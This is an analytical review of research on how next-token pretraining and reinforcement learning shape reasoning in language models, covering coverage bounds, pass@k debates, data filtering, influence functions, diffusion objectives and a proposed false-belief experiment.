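A low enough loss guarantees good coverage. Suppose the model gives a fraction c of answers less than 1/N of their true probability. These answers add at least c × ln N to the KL divergence, and the remaining answers can offset at most c of that. The divergence must therefore be at least c × (ln N − 1), which gives the bound:

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

If the KL divergence is 5 nats, the bound is 0.85 for N = 1,000 and 0.39 for N = 1,000,000. Getting it down to 0.1 would take more than 10²² samples.

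The divergence in this formula is for the whole answer, so it adds up over tokens. Chinchilla's estimated excess loss of 0.157 nats per token would reach 5 nats after 32 tokens. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the bound would be uninformative until N had 69 digits. The bound alone therefore gives no reason to expect a base model to write a correct long answer in any practical number of attempts.

Small improvements in loss can matter a lot for reinforcement learning, though. In the earlier example, learning an inference raised the model's probability for the right token from 0.25 to 0.9. If an answer has ten such tokens, the chance of getting them all right rises from about one in a million to 35%. The model then produces the right answer every few attempts, so reinforcement learning can reward it, whereas before there would almost never have been a right answer to reward.

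### Why coverage can improve faster than loss

The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* explains why coverage may be much better than the bound suggests. Suppose one document in 10,000 has some feature, and a model trains on 5,000 documents. There is a 61% chance that none of them has the feature. In that case, a model that copies the frequencies it has seen gives the feature a probability of zero, so its KL divergence is infinite. Yet only one document in 10,000 is left uncovered. Unlike the divergence, coverage depends only on how often the model fails badly, not on how badly it fails each time.

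Because the loss is logarithmic, each training example to which a model gives less than 1/N of its true probability adds at least ln N to the model's total loss, compared with the true distribution's. Lower losses on other examples can offset some of this, but the proof shows that the offset is very probably limited. A model with too many such failures would therefore have a higher training loss than the true distribution, so it couldn't be the one with the lowest. The resulting limit on Cov_N shrinks as the training data grows, and part of it also shrinks as N grows. Unlike the usual limits on KL divergence, it doesn't explicitly depend on the length of the answer.

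Chen, Huang and colleagues tested this on transformers that learned to find paths through layered graphs. As the number of intermediate layers rose from 8 to 16 to 24, the final KL divergence grew in proportion, but coverage did not change. About 5% of the graphs followed a rule that was too hard to learn from the available data. With longer paths, each failure on these graphs added more nats to the KL divergence, but failures did not become more common.

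In another experiment, sampling results got worse even as KL divergence fell. Each graph had four valid paths, and the model had to choose the one that a hidden rule selected. One rule applied to 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule to the other 10%, but the model could not tell the two kinds of graph apart. During fine-tuning, KL divergence kept falling, while coverage improved at first and then got worse.

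Comparing two models that can't distinguish the graphs shows why. One assigns a probability of 0.5 to each rule's path, and the other assigns 0.9 to one path and 0.1 to the other.

| Probabilities for the two paths | KL (nats) | Success with one sample | Success with ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 82% | 96.5% |

The second model has the lower loss and does better with one attempt, but it does worse with ten because it neglects the less common rule. The team therefore proposes choosing between saved versions of a model by comparing them in pairs. For each version, they count the examples to which a rival gives at least N times as much probability as that version does. They then choose the version whose highest count against any rival is the lowest.

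The theorem assumes that the class of models contains the true distribution of the data, which is doubtful for internet text and a transformer of fixed size. It also describes the model with the lowest training loss, which gradient descent may not find. The paper also shows that, for a simplified linear model, ordinary gradient descent can have coverage that gets worse with length, and that rescaling the gradients fixes this.

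The training data must also contain good answers. If the data contain a correct answer only 10% of the time, a coverage failure of 2% at N = 100 can become a shortfall of 20% on the task, even with a budget on the order of 1,000 samples. Coverage is a property of the model's probabilities, so a model that had memorised the answers would have it too. The theorem helps explain why next-token prediction is a good starting point for later training, but it doesn't show whether the base model reasons.

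### The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks them. Training then makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training lets models solve problems that their base models can't. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

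The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming and visual problems, although most of the starting models there had already been fine-tuned.

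An example with two problems shows how training can raise one score and lower the other:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 5% | 5% | almost 100% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model nine times as successful on average, but it has also made B unsolvable.

With enough attempts, a model can guess the final answer to a mathematics problem without reasoning correctly. The researchers therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems that each model had solved. On a set of school mathematics questions, the base model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model on 23, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success.

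Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing reasoning more likely and that the base model limits what this training can achieve. They argue this partly because the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers. They tested this with only two problems and 16 answers from each model, which is very little evidence for a claim about all reasoning paths. Their pass@k results are much stronger evidence, but they come from particular training runs on models with at most 32 billion parameters.

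Distillation, in which a small model learns from text written by a stronger one, raised scores at every number of attempts. The small model learns by next-token prediction, so in this comparison that objective added new abilities and reinforcement learning didn't. But the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The teacher's reasoning may have been new to the student only because the student was a weaker model.

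### Replies from longer and larger training

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. Training typically draws about eight answers per problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts would almost certainly include a correct answer. Further training on the problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and hurt its performance on other problems.

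In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but it made more problems unsolvable. When the team trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This training had no correct answers to reinforce, so the gain must have come from making wrong answers less likely.

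This is good evidence that reinforcement learning need not narrow what a model can solve. It is weaker evidence of new abilities, because a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The base model could probably have solved some of the "unsolvable" problems with more attempts. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so there is no sharp distinction between creating an ability and making it more likely. A more useful question is how many attempts the base model would have needed.

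Longer training might also make a difference. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter base model without human-written examples of reasoning. They report an initial "discovery" phase, in which the model became able to solve a wider range of problems, followed by a long "sharpening" phase, in which it became more reliable within that range. This fits parts of both positions. Longer training is not enough by itself, since it made pass@256 worse in Yue's experiments and in Chen, Zheng and colleagues' experiments.

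The trillion-parameter model also began to check its own work and to try several approaches in parallel. Tang and colleagues describe these behaviours as spontaneous, because nobody had supplied examples during reinforcement learning. But pretraining text probably contains many examples of people checking their work. The first stage of training also gave longer correct answers more weight, to encourage extended reasoning. Reinforcement learning certainly made these behaviours common, but it is unclear whether they originated there.

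### Varying pretraining and reinforcement learning separately

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what data most large models were pretrained on, which makes the dispute hard to settle with existing models. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems. They controlled the number of arithmetic operations in each problem and its setting, such as a zoo or a school. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct.

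Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On these, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. These gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

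So reinforcement learning can extend an ability well beyond what the base model can do in practice, at least on small artificial tasks. Pretraining probably covered ordinary mathematics and programming well, which plausibly explains Yue's results. It doesn't explain why pass@k fell below the base model's after reinforcement learning, which the loss of variety explains better.

In a second experiment, the team varied how much of a new setting the model saw in pretraining. The pretraining examples in that setting had only two operations, while examples in a familiar setting had up to 20. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skills to the new setting. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. If the share refers to tokens, 1% of the 10-billion-token corpus is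 still about 100 million tokens.

Two more studies test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next problem. When earlier supervised training included chains of two, reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five. When that training included no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning after supervised training helped models combine string operations at different depths.

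The result on chains conflicts with work by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it had learned separately. The results may differ because the base models differed in how often they combined the skills before reinforcement learning. If a model produces a correct chain once in 100 samples, training can reward it, but if the rate is one in a billion, a correct chain will almost certainly never appear during training. Neither result settles whether this explains the conflict, but researchers could check by measuring the rate before reinforcement learning starts.

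Further next-token training can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues tested "mid-training", which keeps the prediction objective but uses text closer to the later tasks. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Mostly mid-training with a little reinforcement learning worked best on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while problems far beyond it needed more reinforcement learning.

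These studies suggest that pretraining supplies the component skills and some chance of combining them, and that reinforcement learning makes the successful combinations reliable and then extends them. The studies cover mathematics and similar tasks with checkable answers, so we can't assume the same division holds for causal reasoning or for tracking what a character believes. The results on Gemma's base model are some direct evidence that pretraining supplied part of its planning ability.

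### Reinforcement pre-training

Reinforcement learning can also use the next-token task. In reinforcement pre-training, which Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced, a model reads part of a text and writes reasoning before it predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct predictions. Any text can supply the answers, so nobody has to write problems or mark solutions.

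Ordinary pretraining gives a model one pass through the network for each prediction. A model that can write out its reasoning before predicting can make longer inferences, such as working through the clues before naming the murderer. This takes much more compute, so the team trained only on tokens that were hard for a smaller model to predict.

Unlike cross-entropy, the reward encourages the model to find the likeliest continuation and ignore the others, which could damage its coverage. Suppose that "delicious" follows "The food was" 75% of the time and "bland" follows 25% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives exactly those probabilities. But a model that always guesses "delicious" gets an average reward of 0.75, while one that guesses in proportion to the true frequencies gets 0.625.

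Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers how to reason, and trained it on text from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. The table shows the percentage of next tokens each model predicted correctly in similar text.

| Model | Easier tokens | Medium tokens | Hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
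| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After reinforcement pre-training, reasoning first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

The starting model was evidently not used to reasoning about single tokens, so the first row is the better comparison. Compared with that row, accuracy rose by more than three points on all three groups of tokens, including 4.1 points on the medium ones, and it kept rising with more training. The model also improved on two broad sets of exam questions, from 68.9% to 71.1% on one and from 36.1% to 39.0% on the other, although the reinforcement learning used only mathematical text.

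The team then gave each model further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The starting model rose from 51.2% to 52.7%, and the one with reinforcement pre-training rose from 56.3% to 58.3%. A third model, which had received ordinary next-token training on the same mathematical text, rose from 10.7% to 13.0%. Its scores were probably so low because a reasoning model had lost its habit of writing out its reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about the value of next-token prediction for a base model. With only 200 test questions, the five-point advantage of reinforcement pre-training over the starting model could also be due to chance.

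Despite its name, the method was tested here only on a model that had already been through pretraining and distillation. To find out whether it could replace part of ordinary pretraining, researchers would need to apply it to a base model and compare the result with next-token training on the same text, using the same amount of computation.

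## Experiments that could tie the objective to an ability

An explanation that ties next-token prediction to an ability should let researchers predict, before they train a model, which ability it will acquire, from which data, at what scale and through what internal mechanism. Most explanations were proposed after the ability had been observed, which makes them hard to refute. For example, a supporter of the compression argument can credit compression if a model tracks a character's false belief, and blame insufficient compression if it doesn't. To make the claim testable, someone has to say in advance how much compression is enough.

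The belief-state experiments come closest to meeting this standard, because the theory predicted the shape of the activations from the data alone. But they used artificial processes with only a few states. No explanation of planning, causal reasoning or agent modelling in models trained on ordinary text seems to make all four predictions yet.

### Changing the properties of the data

Words in ordinary text come in bursts, so a rare name that has appeared once in a document will probably appear again soon. Most words are also rare. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues tested whether these properties produce in-context learning. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters and a ninth whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout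 training, so the network could memorise it. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could copy the label instead.

The researchers then tested the networks on new characters, with labels assigned at random in each sequence, so that only copying would work. Networks did better on this test when more of their training sequences were bursty and when training included more characters. The same changes made them worse at recalling labels they could not copy.

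With 12,800 equally common characters and 10% of sequences not bursty, the networks learned to copy and did not learn the labels. One would not expect this from the lowest possible loss alone, because a network that knew every label would be right on all training sequences, while one that only copied would fail whenever there was nothing to copy. The result fits the regression experiments, in which a greater variety of tasks made networks less likely to memorise.

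When the characters' frequencies instead followed a power law, as word frequencies do, the same network both memorised labels for the common characters and copied labels for new ones.

Recurrent networks of the same size never learned to copy in this experiment. Xie and colleagues' recurrent networks did learn in context on a different artificial task, so how much the architecture matters seems to depend on the task. Chan and colleagues scored only the final label in each sequence and leave next-token training as a question for later work.

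### Removing chosen texts

Researchers can also remove the texts that supposedly teach an ability and train a new model without them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for a specialised area of biology in *Deep Ignorance*, training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice to reach the same 550 billion tokens.

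Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice questions about the subject, so the team also measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still answer questions about the subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to use new ones, which the models must have learned from other text.

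Planning, causal reasoning and agent modelling probably resemble that remaining ability more than the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies, since two other teams had mixed results when they filtered out toxic text. People with false beliefs appear in most novels and much news, so removing all such text would change the corpus in too many other ways for a drop in false-belief scores to be easy to interpret.

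Filtering the training data is better suited to testing the causal parrots objection, which holds that models only recite causal statements from their training text. Researchers could remove every statement about what causes a particular disease but keep the results of the relevant trials, without their conclusions. If the objection is right, the filtered model should do no better than guess when asked what causes that disease. If it often answered correctly, that would count against the objection.

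### Pretraining on artificial data

Artificial data allow more control, because researchers know what structure they contain. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained separate networks with a modified GPT-2 architecture on different cellular automata. They then froze each network and trained only new input and output layers, either to solve puzzles about changing shapes or to predict chess moves. Networks trained on more complex patterns generally learned the puzzles faster and predicted chess moves more accurately, but those trained on some chaotic automata did poorly.

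This resembles the epiplexity experiments, in which networks learned most from a rule that mixed order and disorder. Again, the formal definition of epiplexity doesn't predict the result, because a short program can apply any of the rules. The networks trained on complex patterns also attended more to earlier rows, which the rule doesn't use.

Training time may also confound the comparison. Each network trained until its loss on new data stopped improving, so those with easy rules may have trained for less time. The networks output cell values directly instead of probabilities for tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about cross-entropy in particular.

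Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, came closer to making a proper prediction in advance. They trained transformers briefly on artificial languages made of brackets or repeated strings, and then on ordinary web text. They hypothesised that an artificial language would help if it had nested structure, as sentences do, and a rule that transformers can learn well enough to apply to longer strings. They judged the second property by whether the rule could be written in C-RASP, a restricted programming language whose programs a transformer can always implement.

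| Artificial language | Example | Nested structure | Rule fits C-RASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket | ((())) | yes | yes |
| Many types, properly nested | ([{}]) | yes | no |
| Many types, allowed to cross | ([{])} | yes | yes |
| Copying | 123123 | no | no |

As predicted, crossing brackets helped most and copying didn't help. Random strings made the later loss worse, so extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit. But properly nested brackets of many types came second, ahead of the single type, even though only the single type has both properties. The hypothesis therefore needs to change, perhaps to account for the number of different symbols, since the single-bracket language has only two.

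For a model with 1 billion parameters, training on about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets reduced the total number of tokens needed to reach a given loss by 33%, from 1.63 billion to 1.10 billion. The team also trained smaller models on imitation data that matched the frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples in the bracket strings but did not follow the rule. This data helped less than the real strings, so the rule itself contributed something beyond the local statistics.

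To look for the mechanism, the team identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets after the bracket stage. They then trained the network on web text and switched off the other half. The network did better on web text and grammar tests than it did with a random half of its heads, or with only the heads that had mattered less for brackets. It had evidently reused what it learned from brackets. But the experiment doesn't show what the reused heads compute, and scores on some of the grammar tests fell.

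*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that particular kinds of algorithm-generated data improve particular algorithmic skills. A comparable study of agent modelling would need artificial data in which agents act on different information.

### Tracing answers back to documents

Instead of changing the data, researchers can start from a model's answer and estimate which training documents made it more likely. The exact method would be to remove one document, train the model again and compare the answers, which is far too expensive. Influence functions approximate the result:

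influence of document x on an answer ≈ −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here f is the log-probability of the answer and L(x) is the loss on the document. The gradient ∇L(x) shows how training on the document would push the weights, and ∇f shows how a change in the weights would affect the answer. The matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the weights would actually move. H is too big to compute for a large model, so researchers have to approximate it too.

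*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions.

If the models had retrieved stored answers to the mathematical questions, documents containing those answers should have ranked high. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, it appeared only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. A document that helped with one mathematical question often helped with others that needed the same procedure. For questions about finding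 the slope of a line between two points, documents giving the method as code or a formula ranked in the larger model's top 100 for all 20 questions.

The absence of answers is informative only if the answers were in the sample. In a partial search of the sample, the team found at least one step of the solution for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one. For the slope and equation questions, they found only three steps in total. The rest of the pretraining data may also contain more influential documents. The evidence that documents have similar influence across questions is stronger, because the similarity mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

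The method also treated attention as fixed and ignored the fine-tuning that taught the models to follow instructions. Documents that demonstrate a procedure could strengthen either a general method or a collection of numerical shortcuts. Ruis and colleagues checked their rankings by removing influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and training again, which reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. Doing the same with pretraining data would combine tracing with removal, but each test would require a new pretraining run.

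### Changing the objective

To find out whether left-to-right prediction matters, researchers can compare it with masked diffusion. This method hides a random share of the tokens and trains the network to recover them from the visible ones on both sides. If t is the probability of hiding each token, the loss on a text is:

loss = average over t from 0 to 1 of (1/t) × Σ −log P(hidden token | visible tokens)

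This is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the text, so training still pushes the model towards the true distribution. It is also the average loss from predicting the tokens one at a time in a random order. As with the chess games, the order doesn't affect a perfect model's total loss, but some orders may be much harder for a real network. *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of model architectures, notes that older masked models such as BERT hid a fixed share of tokens, whereas this method must vary the share.

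Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained such a model, LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters. It was competitive with LLaMA3 8B at in-context learning, could follow instructions after fine-tuning, and beat GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports better results from a successor of the same size. In-context learning therefore doesn't require left-to-right training, and an explanation of it that depended on that order would be wrong.

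Left-to-right training takes less compute than diffusion to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to measure the difference. Some of these models processed text in blocks from left to right, using diffusion only within each block.

| Diffusion method | Compute needed, relative to left-to-right training |
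|---|---|
| Whole text, scored with the upper bound | 17.8 times |
| Whole text, scored with the exact likelihood | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 times |
| Blocks of 32, with separate networks for finished and hidden text | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8, with separate networks | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4, with separate networks | 3.0 times |

The gap shrinks as the method gets closer to ordinary left-to-right prediction. Average scores on eight benchmarks mostly put the methods in the same order as their losses, which supports the view that likelihood matters more than how a model reaches it. But the comparison matched the methods on compute, not loss. It also left out three benchmarks because the small models' scores were indistinguishable from chance or noise, and one of these, COPA, tests everyday causal reasoning.

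A better test would compare models with equal loss. Under the fitted scaling laws, a left-to-right model trained with 3 × 10¹⁹ operations and a model using blocks of four trained with 10²⁰ should differ in loss by only about 0.03 nats per token. The test would need a closer match than this, because 0.03 nats is more than 20 times the gain from the inference in the earlier example. If closely matched pairs differed consistently in causal reasoning or agent modelling, likelihood alone could not explain those abilities.

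If the explanation of the star-graph planning failure is right, diffusion models should learn the shortcut less often, because their training often hides the steps that a left-to-right model would copy from. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) tested a different effect of order by giving models a written plan before they solved a problem. On a set of school maths questions, the plan helped a diffusion model about twice as much as a left-to-right one. The paper attributes this to diffusion models lacking their own step-by-step chain. But on Countdown, both kinds of model improved from 19.1% to 31.2%, so diffusion models don't always benefit more.

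### Checkpoints and matched loss

A finished network doesn't show how it acquired an ability, but researchers can save copies during training and check whether an internal representation appears at the same time as the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If a model could answer false-belief questions correctly before intervening on its representation of beliefs had any effect, it must at first have used another method. The final copy can also mislead, because the networks that learned linear regression sometimes found the general method and later lost it.

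Matching the average loss isn't enough to make two models comparable. Liu and colleagues' sabotaged network had almost the same loss as the normal one but represented grammar less well. For a rare ability, researchers should also match the loss on the tokens whose prediction depends on it. Otherwise, one model may have learned more about those tokens and the other more about something else.

### A proposed experiment on false beliefs

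The following proposed experiment would test whether a network learns a general rule about what characters know. Its numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out. Ben moves them to a shelf and phones to tell her, then moves them to a box without telling her. A network that tracks what Anna believes would correctly predict that she will look on the shelf. One that only tracks the keys would predict the box, and one that has learned that people who were away look where they left things would predict the drawer.

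A program would plan millions of stories in which Anna's keys are moved to a new place six times. Anna sees, hears about or misses each move, which gives 3⁶ = 729 patterns. A language model would write the stories in varied prose, and researchers would check samples against the plans. In the main corpus, Anna looks in the last place she knew about. The control corpus contains the same stories, except that she always looks where the keys really are. Where she looks is fully predictable in both, but only the main corpus requires a model to track what she knows.

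The researchers would train networks of several sizes from scratch on 5, 50 or 500 of the patterns and test each network on patterns it had not seen. They would use the smallest networks to estimate how many patterns a network needs to learn the general rule, then publish a prediction for the largest networks before training them.

Guessing among seven places gives a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95 nats, on the search word, but this adds only 0.01 nats to the average loss over a 200-token story. Researchers should therefore compare networks trained on different numbers of patterns at equal loss on the search word in familiar patterns, as well as at equal average loss. For the main and control networks, they would match the loss on the rest of the story, which is identical in both corpora.

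At each checkpoint, the researchers would use linear probes to read the keys' real location and where each character thinks they are. The control networks provide a baseline, because a probe might compute Anna's belief from a simple record of events. The researchers would then replace the activations that represent Anna's belief with those from another story. If the network uses them as a record of her belief, its prediction of where she looks should change, but its predictions about Ben and the real location should not. As a control, the researchers would also make random changes of the same size.

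| Theory | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss determines ability | Networks with equal loss on the search word do equally well on new patterns | Networks with equal loss have different scores |
| Compression | Networks learn the general rule once it is shorter than a list of patterns | Networks trained on 500 patterns still fail on new ones |
| Belief states | Probes can read each character's belief, and replacing it changes that character's search | Networks predict searches well, but neither probes nor replacements reveal a belief |
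| Limited computation | The main corpus has higher epiplexity than the control | Networks learn to track beliefs, but epiplexity is no higher |
| Variety in the data | Networks switch to the general rule above some number of patterns, which is higher for larger networks | Success on new patterns doesn't depend on the number of training patterns |
| Shortcuts only | Networks fail on new patterns, however many they trained on | Networks succeed on new patterns, and replacing a belief has the predicted effect |

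The compression and variety explanations both predict a switch to the general rule, but they differ on whether network size affects when it happens. A wider network doesn't make the rule longer or the list shorter, so compression gives no reason for the switch to come later. But in the regression experiments, wider networks needed more variety before they generalised. If the same happened here, description length could not be the whole explanation.

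A failed probe would be weak evidence that the network doesn't represent a character's belief, because the network could store the belief in a form that linear probes can't read. A successful probe would support the claim only for stories with clear rules about who learns what. Researchers could add the main corpus to web text for one model and the control corpus for another, but web text already contains so many characters with false beliefs that the two models might hardly differ.
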